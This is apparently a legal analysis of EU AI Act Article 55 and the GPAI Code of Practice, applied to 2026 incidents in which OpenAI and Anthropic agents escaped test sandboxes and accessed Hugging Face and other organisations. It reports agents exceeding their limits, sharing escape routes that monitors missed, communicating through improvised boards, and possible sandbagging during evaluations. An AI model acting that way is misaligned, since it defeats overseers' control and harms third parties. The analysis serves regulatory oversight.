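The duty in point (a) applies mostly before a model's release. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should perform the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", through internal or independent external testing as appropriate. A provider could therefore argue that the Act allows it to do all the testing in-house.

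Signatories of the Code have also promised, under Appendix 3.5, to have qualified outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own teams. A company may do without outside evaluators only if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

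Outside testing continues after release. Measure 3.5 gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the agreed rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

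The AI Office can check most of this from records. It can ask who tested each model, for how long and on which version, and what the company did with the results. Measure 7.4 also requires a company to include any available reports from outside evaluators in its report on each model, or to justify their absence. For a signatory, a release with no outside testing and no valid exception would be the simplest failure to prove. The company could still comply with point (a), but it would have to show that its internal testing was just as good.

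The summer's incidents complicate this duty because they happened during testing. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, published by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, summarises OpenAI's account. By that account, OpenAI was measuring how well a model could find and exploit software flaws with its safety restrictions switched off.

The Code encourages tests of this kind. Appendix 3.2 requires companies to draw out a model's full abilities, at least to the level a malicious user could reach, and Appendix 3.4 provides for access to versions with few safeguards. OpenAI can fairly say that a weaker test would have revealed less about the danger. However, the duty to test a dangerous ability does not excuse testing it in a poorly sealed environment, because Appendix 3.4 also directs companies to consider the security risks of such access and to take appropriate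 security measures for the evaluation.

A breakout can also invalidate the test, because the score no longer measures what the company intended if the model got its answers from somebody else's server. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate and free of flaws in method. A company that knew of a breakout and still used the affected score to justify a release would have a weak case that it had met this requirement.

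Other evidence of a breach of point (a) would include:

- no serious test of the model's ability to act autonomously or attack computer systems;
- adversarial tests that the company ran but did not document;
- evaluators with too little time (the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods);
- no attempt to find out whether the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

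### Assessing and reducing systemic risk

Point (b) fits the incidents best, because it covers harm that a model may do to others. The Code turns it into a sequence of steps:

1. The company writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks (Measure 1.1). The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final approval (Measure 1.4).
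2. It identifies the risks of each model and develops scenarios in which they could materialise (Measures 2.1 and 2.2).
3. It gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be (Measures 3.1 to 3.4).
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin (Measure 4.1).
5. It continues developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model (Measure 4.2).

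As part of this process, every signatory must assess every model for the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4, which include loss of control and cyber offence. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.

Loss of control fits the summer's incidents better than cyber offence does. The description of cyber offence mainly covers models that make attacks easier for malicious people, but no person had asked the models to attack Hugging Face or the other organisations. The two risks overlap, because a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it escapes.

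Point (b) covers "possible" systemic risks and their sources, so the Commission need not prove that a large-scale disaster took place. That holds even if a company objects that neither risk materialised, on the grounds that it could shut the model down throughout and that a break-in at a few organisations is far from harm across the EU. The potential sources of systemic risk listed in Appendix 1.3 include offensive cyber capabilities, the ability to evade human oversight, poor infrastructure security, and "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard to legal duties. A breakout that did little damage can still reveal several of these.

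#### What OpenAI knew before the breach

The best public evidence on point (b) is the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their sandbox, the closed test environment. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The report also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

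These facts matter more to the legal case than the breach itself. The DIGITAL SME Alliance writes that the model used an unknown software flaw, which a company can hardly be expected to fix, but it should react when its own staff see models getting out. The late-May observation may have been what the Code calls a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

If a near miss suggests that a model's risks may no longer be acceptable, Measure 1.3 of the Code requires the company to review whether its Framework is good enough and whether staff have followed it. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report on the model if the near miss materially undermines the case for calling the risk acceptable. The AI Office would therefore want to know who saw the signals, whether anyone reassessed the risk, and who had the authority to stop the test. Measure 8.1 requires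 companies to assign such responsibilities clearly.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is likely to be central to its defence. Large test programmes probably produce many odd results, and signals that look obvious after a break-in may have been hard to pick out before it. This defence would be stronger if the internal record contains only a few ambiguous log entries, and much weaker if it shows that a manager received a clear warning and let the test continue.

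The finding about training suggests a source of the risk, and point (b) expressly covers sources of risk. If the models learned in training that exploiting their environment was rewarded, stronger containment during testing would address only part of the problem. OpenAI's plan of action covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) and incident response, so as written it addresses both containment and the models' learned behaviour.

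When the May and June signals came, these duties already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Whether the duties covered the particular models is a separate dispute, which depends partly on what "development" means in point (b).

#### What changed after July

The Commission's question about changes to risk assessment corresponds closely to Measures 1.3 and 7.6. Both also apply to incidents involving "similar" models, which can include another company's models if they have comparable abilities and tendencies. OpenAI's disclosure in July could therefore have obliged Anthropic and other signatories with comparable models to review their own Frameworks, even if they had found no incidents themselves.

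The AI Office can check the answers against the companies' Safety and Security Model Reports. A company must supply one by the time it puts a model on the market, although the AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days (Measure 7.7). In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning (Measure 7.2). It also describes the test results, the safeguards and their limitations (Measure 7.3). Each update includes a dated log of what changed and why. Companies must normally send updated reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

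If a company's spring report relied on a sandbox to keep the risk of loss of control acceptable, and models then escaped from that sandbox, the company would need a new safeguard or a new argument that the risk was acceptable. If its next report repeated the old reasoning, the Commission would have good evidence that the company was no longer assessing the risk properly.

An obvious weakness of Model Reports is that the companies write them. The advocacy groups behind the open letter that Uuk summarises object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. As a modest check, the Code requires companies to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and to supply more if the AI Office asks (Measure 7.3).

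The strongest evidence of a breach of point (b) would be a Framework with no realistic scenario for a model escaping from a test, a decision to continue after the company's own criteria called for a stop, or repeated escapes through the same weakness. Records showing that the company had foreseen an escape, used several independent barriers and stopped the model quickly would be evidence against a breach. An escape from an environment that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake would be harder to defend than an escape through an unknown flaw.

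### Does the cybersecurity duty cover a model that attacks others?

The DIGITAL SME Alliance writes that OpenAI had a duty to secure GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved, because it was already available in Europe. Point (d) clearly covers protecting a model, for example from theft. It is open to dispute whether it also covers protecting others from attacks by the model, such as stopping Sol from breaking into Hugging Face.

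#### The case for protecting only the model

As worded, point (d) covers "the general-purpose AI model" and its physical infrastructure, and Hugging Face's servers are neither. Recital 115 mostly lists threats to a model from outsiders or careless staff, such as leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. The measures it suggests, such as securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and controlling physical access, are also meant to protect the model.

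The Code supports this reading too. Commitment 6, on security, covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". A model is exempt from it if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, since a thief would gain little, but not if the aim is containment, because a weaker model can still attack somebody.

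The structure of Article 55 also supports a narrow reading of point (d). Point (b) already covers the harm a model may do, so a broad reading of point (d) would largely duplicate it. The narrow reading is arguably fairer too, because a company should be able to tell from the text which conduct the Commission can fine, and few readers would take "cybersecurity protection for the model" to mean protecting third parties from the model.

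#### The case for including attacks by the model

The best argument for the broader reading is that the same recital lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things cybersecurity should take into account, with no mention of who does the circumventing. A sandbox is a safety measure, so a model that breaks out of one has circumvented it.

The AI Act does not define cybersecurity, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act (Regulation 2019/881) does. Its definition includes protecting computer systems, their users and "other persons affected by cyber threats". Under that definition, Hugging Face is one of the parties that cybersecurity should protect.

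The Code also treats models as potential attackers. Its definition of insider threats includes "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Companies must state in their Security Goal which attackers they intend to resist, and these must include insiders (Measure 6.1). Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes, including virtual machines and isolated code execution, among the security measures, which suggests that a sandbox failure should count as a security failure.

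#### Which reading is stronger

The narrower reading is stronger for the harm to outside organisations. "Circumvention of safety measures" appears in a sentence about risks "associated with malicious use or attacks", so it more naturally refers to people removing a model's safeguards or tricking it into ignoring them. A recital also cannot extend an article beyond its wording, because the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force. The definition in the Cybersecurity Act supports the broader reading less than it first seems to, because point (d) narrows the general term by naming what the provider must protect.

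The sandboxes in Appendix 4.4 are also specifically meant to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. An agent's weights are usually on different servers from the sandbox where it runs code, so a model can reach the internet and attack a third party without accessing its own weights.

Still, the same breakout can raise both issues. Point (d) would apply if the model could have reached its own weights, if it moved through the company's servers on its way out, or if the weak controls that let it escape also protected the infrastructure behind the model. The AI Office needs the companies' logs and network plans to find out whether any of these is true, which is itself a good reason to ask about containment under the heading of security.

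If the Commission brings a case over the attacks, point (b) is the safer basis, and the Commission could add point (d) where the company's own systems were exposed. Under point (b), it would need to show that the company poorly managed the risk of its model harming others. Under point (d), it would need to show that the company poorly protected the model or its infrastructure, but not that any outsider suffered damage.

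Appendix 4 suggests what the evidence for a breach of point (d) might look like:

- copies of unreleased weights that the company had not registered or encrypted (Appendix 4.2);
- no barrier against a model copying itself out (Appendix 4.4);
- no tools to detect intrusions on the company's networks (Appendix 4.5);
- a security team that saw an alert and did not respond in time (Appendix 4.5).

OpenAI's June alert may be relevant to the last of these, depending on what the alert showed and which systems were at risk. Measure 6.2 lets a company use an alternative that achieves the same objective, so a missing measure is not conclusive. The company must justify the alternative in its Model Report, so an explanation that first appeared in a reply to the AI Office would be less convincing.

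### Monitoring how models are used

On 31 July, after both companies' disclosures, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Monitoring comes under point (b) of the Act rather than a separately named duty, and Recital 114 gives monitoring after release as one way to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks.

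Measure 3.5 of the Code gives examples of ways to monitor a model, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A company that offers products built on its own model must also monitor the model in those products. Evidence of a breach could be that a company collected such information but never used it to reassess the risk, or that it had no way of noticing that customers' agents were attacking other systems.

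Measure 3.5 applies only once a model is on the market, so it would not cover a test of an unreleased model. Before release, the relevant provisions are Measure 1.2, which requires continuous assessment throughout the model's life, and Measure 5.1, which lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. The AI Office's question about monitoring use is therefore mainly about products. It is relevant to the incidents only if a released model was involved, as the DIGITAL SME Alliance says GPT-5.6 Sol was.

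### Models that are harder to monitor

The Commission's later question about monitorability has a less obvious basis in these duties. The legal problem arises when a company relies on reading a model's reasoning to keep the risk acceptable. Article 55 does not require a model to reason in a form that people can read, so a company does not break the law merely by building a model whose reasoning is less visible.

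A company might let an agent work with few restrictions because a second system reads the agent's written reasoning and stops the agent if it plans an attack. If the next model can plan the same attack without writing the plan down, the second system will miss more attacks, even though nobody has changed it. The company would then have to find another safeguard, such as tighter limits on the agent's network access, or accept that the risk has grown.

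The Code already addressed this in 2025. Measure 7.5 requires Model Reports to tell the AI Office about material changes in systemic risk, and one of its examples is a written chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans". Measure 5.1 mentions filtering out training data that might make a model's written reasoning unfaithful, and new techniques for making reasoning more transparent. Appendix 1.3 includes the ability to evade human oversight among the sources of risk.

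Poor visibility into a model's reasoning also affects testing under point (a). Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by hiding its abilities. If they can no longer rely on the model's written reasoning, they need other evidence that a good result is genuine. A company that kept using its old tests would have to explain why they still worked.

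The most useful evidence on this question would be the companies' own measurements of how often their monitors catch bad behaviour, compared across successive models. A falling detection rate would not by itself show a breach. But a company would find it much harder to show that it had assessed and mitigated the risk if it knew the rate was falling, did not tell the AI Office, and kept using the same monitor to justify giving its agents the same freedom.

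## The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (as reproduced in Springlex, 2024). Providers must report this information to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, without waiting to be asked.

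The duty requires companies to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. A company that finds out about an incident three months late because nobody was checking the logs may have failed to keep track, even if it reports the incident the day it finds out. The report must also cover possible corrective measures. The Commission's October question about what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed therefore overlaps with what they should already have reported, if the incidents were "serious" in the legal sense.

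The Act does not define "without undue delay" or give model providers a deadline in days. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses the same phrase for data breaches but adds a limit of 72 hours where feasible. Only the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for AI models.

### The separate duty in Article 73

Article 73 of the Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications. These providers report to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. Article 73 sets its own deadlines, normally 15 days, but ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

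Article 73 is very unlikely to cover the summer's incidents, because an internal test of a model's hacking ability is not a high-risk product on the market. Both duties could apply if a customer built a high-risk product on a general-purpose model and the product caused serious harm. The customer would report under Article 73 and the model's provider under Article 55.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the duty in Article 55(1)(c), as its introduction states. It may still help clarify the definition of a serious incident, which the two articles share.

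### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- (a) a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
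- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The list of four harms includes neither cyberattacks nor loss of control, so a model's escape from a test counts as a serious incident only if one of those harms follows. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) also notes that key terms in the definition are vague.

The definition of a serious incident fits Article 55 awkwardly because it covers incidents of an AI system, while the duty to report falls on the provider of a model. A model is only one component of a system, so a company could argue that a model on its own can never have a serious incident. But that reading would deprive point (c) of almost all its effect, and the EU courts avoid such readings.

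Recital 115 offers a better solution. As published on ai-act-law.eu under the title *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, it says the provider must report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Read with Article 3(49), this means the duty applies when something goes wrong in a system containing the model and the model is a cause.

The mismatch should matter little for the summer's incidents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A model that runs code and uses tools in a sandbox probably qualifies, even if only the company's own test team uses it. The mismatch would matter more if a thief copied a model's weights from a server, because no AI system would have malfunctioned.

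### The deadlines in the Code

Commitment 9 of the safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) sets specific deadlines for the requirement to report "without undue delay". The table compares these deadlines with Article 73.

| Harm | First report under the Code | Deadline under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
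| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances". It sets some other deadlines in "business days" but the reporting deadlines only in "days", which probably means calendar days.

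The outer limit under Article 73 runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, while the Code's timetable starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the Code, a developer that reads about a hack in the news therefore has no deadline until it learns that its own model was involved.

Signatories must also report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. The Code's deadlines run from awareness, so it is not entirely clear whether a suspicion is enough to start them. It probably should be, because otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its investigation.

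The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company may leave out information it doesn't yet have, but it must record what is missing.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must add an analysis of the root cause, including any failure of the safeguards. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

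The Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The form follows the Code's list of required information.

#### A deadline without a matching harm

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the Act does not mention them. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so on a strict reading a company must report a breach within five days only if it also causes one of the four harms in that definition. Another possible reading is that the drafters regarded a serious breach as a serious incident in its own right.

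The strict reading is probably right about what the Act requires, since a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to a regulation. But a signatory would take a risk by relying on that reading, because Measure 9.3 expressly names cyberattacks. A company that did not report one would have to explain why it had signed a commitment that appears to cover it.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a serious incident?

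Most parts of the definition are easily met here. OpenAI's agents were very likely an AI system, and breaking into another company's servers is an incident in any ordinary sense. The agents caused the breach directly. The definition also covers indirect causes, so weak security at Hugging Face would make no difference even if it had helped them.

The harm is harder to establish. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and a contained intrusion is not an irreversible disruption, even if Hugging Face's servers counted as critical infrastructure. The remaining possibilities are harm to fundamental rights or to property.

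The case based on fundamental rights depends on whether the agents reached personal data. Hugging Face reported access to a "limited set of internal datasets and several credentials", as quoted in IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. If those datasets contained personal data, the agents may have processed it without a legal basis, which would breach the GDPR if the GDPR applied to OpenAI's test. The GDPR exists to protect a fundamental right, so such a breach would count as harm (c). Inadequate security at Hugging Face could also be an infringement, but the Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that unauthorised access is not enough by itself to show that a company's security measures were inappropriate.

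The property argument depends on the word "serious". A company whose production systems have been open to an intruder has to investigate, replace credentials and often rebuild servers. Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that OpenAI said the incident also compromised four accounts at four more companies, and that one of them, New York-based Modal, confirmed it was affected. But the agents took a limited amount of data, and it is debatable whether copying data harms "property" at all. A figure for the victims' losses would help, but none appears to have published one.

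Legal commentators disagree about whether the breach had to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the duty regardless of the amount of harm, because the Act exempts testing before release and the duty applies only to models on the market.

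Leaving that exemption aside, the breach probably meets the definition, though not by much. The number of victims makes the property argument plausible, and the case would be much stronger if personal data were involved. OpenAI had a separate reason to report as a signatory of the Code, whose five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks.

### Did OpenAI report in time?

Whether OpenAI met the deadline depends on when it learned that its models were involved and when it told the Commission. Neither date is public, but other dates narrow the range.

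Hugging Face's engineers noticed the intrusion in mid-July, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. Reuters, as carried by Calcalist, reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained it, contacted the FBI and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI disputes parts of the Reuters account without specifying which. News outlets were covering OpenAI's own disclosure by 22 July.

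The Commission heard before the public did. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that it had been "informed by the two providers of incidents bilaterally before they become public", a remark quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission by 22 July at the latest:

- It met the five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach if it learned of its models' role on 17 July or later.
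- It met the 15-day deadline for serious harm to property, or for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, if it learned on 7 July or later.

If OpenAI informed the Commission before 22 July, it could have learned earlier by the same amount and still have been on time. Based on the Reuters account, it almost certainly met the longer deadline and probably met the shorter one. That conclusion could change if its internal records contain evidence that somebody connected its agents with Hugging Face before Hugging Face went public.

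The warning signs in May and June don't start the reporting period for this incident, because the break-in had not yet happened. They are more relevant to the duty to keep track. Küsters, summarising a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, writes that the company's monitoring system did not detect its agents sharing ways out of the sandbox. An unrelated outage revealed the activity roughly two months later. A prompt report in July would not excuse the monitoring system's inability to detect such behaviour.

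If OpenAI filed its first report on 22 July, updates were due by 19 August and 16 September unless it had resolved the incident before then. If it considered the incident resolved on 26 August, when it released its technical report and plan of action, its final report was due by 25 October. But publishing a plan does not mean the measures in it have been adopted, so the AI Office could reasonably have regarded the incident as unresolved and expected further updates.

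It is not known whether OpenAI sent any of these follow-up reports. The Commission's question about what had changed suggests that any reports OpenAI did send were incomplete.

### Anthropic's late discovery

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations in incidents dating back to April, which the company disclosed on 30 July. Its deadlines under the Code started only when it learned of its models' role, which was after April. If Anthropic informed the Commission on 30 July, just before publishing, it met the five-day deadline only if it had learned of that role on 25 July or later. If it told the Commission privately before then, the 25 July cutoff would be earlier too. Calcalist's report does not give the date Anthropic found out.

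The harm is also less clear than in OpenAI's case. Unauthorised access to a computer system may be a crime, but it isn't one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The AI Office would need to know what the models did once inside, including whether they reached personal data or damaged anything. Of the Code's deadlines, the five-day one for serious cybersecurity breaches again fits best.

The duty to keep track of incidents is the bigger problem for Anthropic, because about three months passed between the earliest incident and the disclosure. Anthropic acknowledged that "real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs" would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It later clarified that it had such monitoring, but that the monitoring was not configured for this kind of event because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

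That explanation is candid, but it may not help much legally. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to consider several methods of detecting incidents and to review outside sources such as media reports and incident databases. Media reports would not have revealed a break-in that the victims had not noticed, so the company's own logs were the obvious place to look. The duty stays with the provider even when an outside partner makes the mistake. Still, one misconfigured monitor is weaker evidence of a breach than having no monitoring at all.

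### Legal reports or voluntary notices?

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face as the kind of report the AI Act requires. An earlier Euractiv story described it as a notification under the Act. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also states that OpenAI notified EU authorities, and links to a recording in the Commission's video archive as its source.

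Some other evidence suggests a less formal exchange. The Commission official who spoke on 31 July used the words "informed" and "bilaterally" and cited no article. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews's report, describes the documents that the AI Office found insufficient as voluntarily disclosed. But those documents may not have been the incident notices, since the companies could have filed a required report in July and volunteered other material later.

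In September, Euractiv asked a Commission spokesperson about another OpenAI incident. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company but had not received an official incident report. The office evidently does not treat every conversation as a report. Euractiv contrasted that case with the Hugging Face one, which makes it fairly likely that OpenAI's notice in July was a report under Article 55(1)(c). For Anthropic, the only public evidence is the official's remark, which is too vague to support a conclusion.

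The label has limited legal effect. Article 55(1)(c) prescribes no form, so an email with all the relevant information could satisfy it, while a completed form that left out a major fact might not. Filing a report also does not concede that the duty applied. The Commission's form makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company unsure whether the research exemption applies could therefore report an incident and still argue later that it was exempt.

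If OpenAI's notice was a formal report, the company also committed to the Code's timetable for updates and a final report. If it was an informal courtesy, the AI Office may have received only a summary of the breach, which would help to explain why it sent formal questions in October.

### The dormant wiki

In September OpenAI confirmed an incident that shows how much can fall below the reporting threshold. Its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The activity dated from the spring, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before saying anything publicly.

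Agents clearly did something nobody intended on someone else's website, but it is much harder to identify any of the four harms. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, goes through the list and finds no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no published sign of a fundamental-rights infringement. Filling a disused website with chatter is also far from serious harm to property.

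The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches doesn't clearly cover the incident either. Posting on a wiki that anyone can edit is not a breach of its security, though it might be if the agents got around a login or a block. Based on the public facts, the incident probably was not reportable. OpenAI's weeks of silence would then have been lawful under Article 55(1)(c), though bad for public trust.

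#### Conflicting accounts of a report

Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident anyway. In early September, The Next Web (*OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*) and Hennis both wrote that the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. Hennis attributes the confirmation to the spokesman Thomas Regnier, who added that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident, and linked to its own story about the same "tick-box" warning.

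The two sides therefore seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from the same remarks. Regnier may have answered a question about the wiki by referring to the report on Hugging Face. Euractiv's version is slightly more likely, because it is later and Euractiv had just asked the Commission about OpenAI's record of reporting. But Euractiv does not attribute its sentence on the wiki to the spokesperson, so it is still unclear which version is right.

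If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported the most serious of its known incidents and left out the lesser ones, which Euractiv takes as a sign that the company reads the duty fairly narrowly. That reading is defensible for the wiki. If Hennis is right, the company reported something it probably did not have to, but it would have had a practical reason to do so because it had just promised the public a new framework for disclosing unexpected behaviour.

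#### Near misses

The Act does not mention near misses, and the Code mostly uses them as a reason for companies to review their own risk assessments. The wiki could still have belonged in a report on a serious incident. Under Measure 9.2, such a report must eventually include any patterns from the company's monitoring of released models that are reasonably likely to be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. Euractiv describes the wiki as an improvised discussion forum for OpenAI's agents. According to Küsters, agents in the Hugging Face case had also turned a piece of internal software into a shared message board.

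If the same released model was involved in both, the wiki could be part of such a pattern, and OpenAI should have covered it in its later reports on Hugging Face. If only unreleased models used the wiki, this provision would not apply because it concerns monitoring after release.

The other incident Euractiv asked the Commission about involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Even on the researchers' account, a failed attempt that harmed nobody would be a near miss, so the lack of an official report does not establish a breach of Article 55(1)(c).

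GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The gap also exists in California, where officials said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold in state law.

Until the EU changes its rules, the AI Office can get information about lesser incidents by asking for it. Its October question covers every breach of containment, whether or not it caused serious harm. The answers will also let the AI Office check how each company has applied the reporting threshold. If a company lists an unreported breakout that damaged another organisation's systems, the AI Office can ask why the company didn't report it.

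## Whether the Act covers models still being tested

OpenAI and Anthropic could object to all of these duties by arguing that the incidents happened during testing and that the AI Act exempts testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers extend in such cases. One of them, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on models that companies are still testing.

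### The objection

The argument is short:

1. The Act does not apply to testing that takes place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.
2. The OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out during testing of that kind.
3. The Act therefore does not apply to the incidents.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The digital omnibus did not change this wording, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

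Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Scannell also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Scannell said the law "never envisaged" such escapes.

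Küsters, of the think tank cep, applies the same reasoning to Hugging Face: "the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal". But Küsters sees this as a gap in the law. Companies run their most demanding tests before launch, so the exemption covers the riskiest ones. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-launch tests.

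### The Commission's answers

The Commission has given answers that are hard to reconcile. An official accepted much of the objection, telling Euronews anonymously that "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market", as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

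In September the Commission had given Soares a broader account, saying that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". That lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and ends when the company retires the model. On 9 October Virkkunen likewise called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

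Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources gave yet another account in December, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption.

These differences matter because they affect which conduct the Commission can examine. On the official's account, the escape makes the Act enforceable. If the company's duties also began only then, the Commission could examine how it reported and repaired the damage, but not whether it had built a weak sandbox or ignored an alert beforehand, because a company cannot breach a duty it does not yet have. The theory that Bloomberg reports would cover those earlier failures because it places the breach before the escape. It works only if the company already had duties during its research, which the lifecycle argument is meant to establish.

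The statements are consistent if the duties apply throughout a model's life and the Commission chooses not to enforce them until something goes wrong. The official's words, "we won't enforce", fit this reading. They would also be of little help to a company in court, because EU judges protect a company's expectations only if an authorised source gave it precise and unconditional assurances, and an anonymous remark to a journalist does not meet that test.

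### Does an escape place a model on the market?

Under Article 3(9) and (10), a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially in the EU, for distribution or use, whether or not it charges for it. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, it has not been supplied to that company. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, likewise says that making any product available presupposes an offer or agreement between at least two people.

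"Putting into service" does not fit either. Article 3(11) applies the term to AI systems, not to models on their own. It also requires the provider to supply the system for its "intended purpose", either to a user for the first time or for the provider's own use in the EU. OpenAI intended its agents to solve problems inside a sandbox, so Scannell is right that an escape does not by itself put an agent into service.

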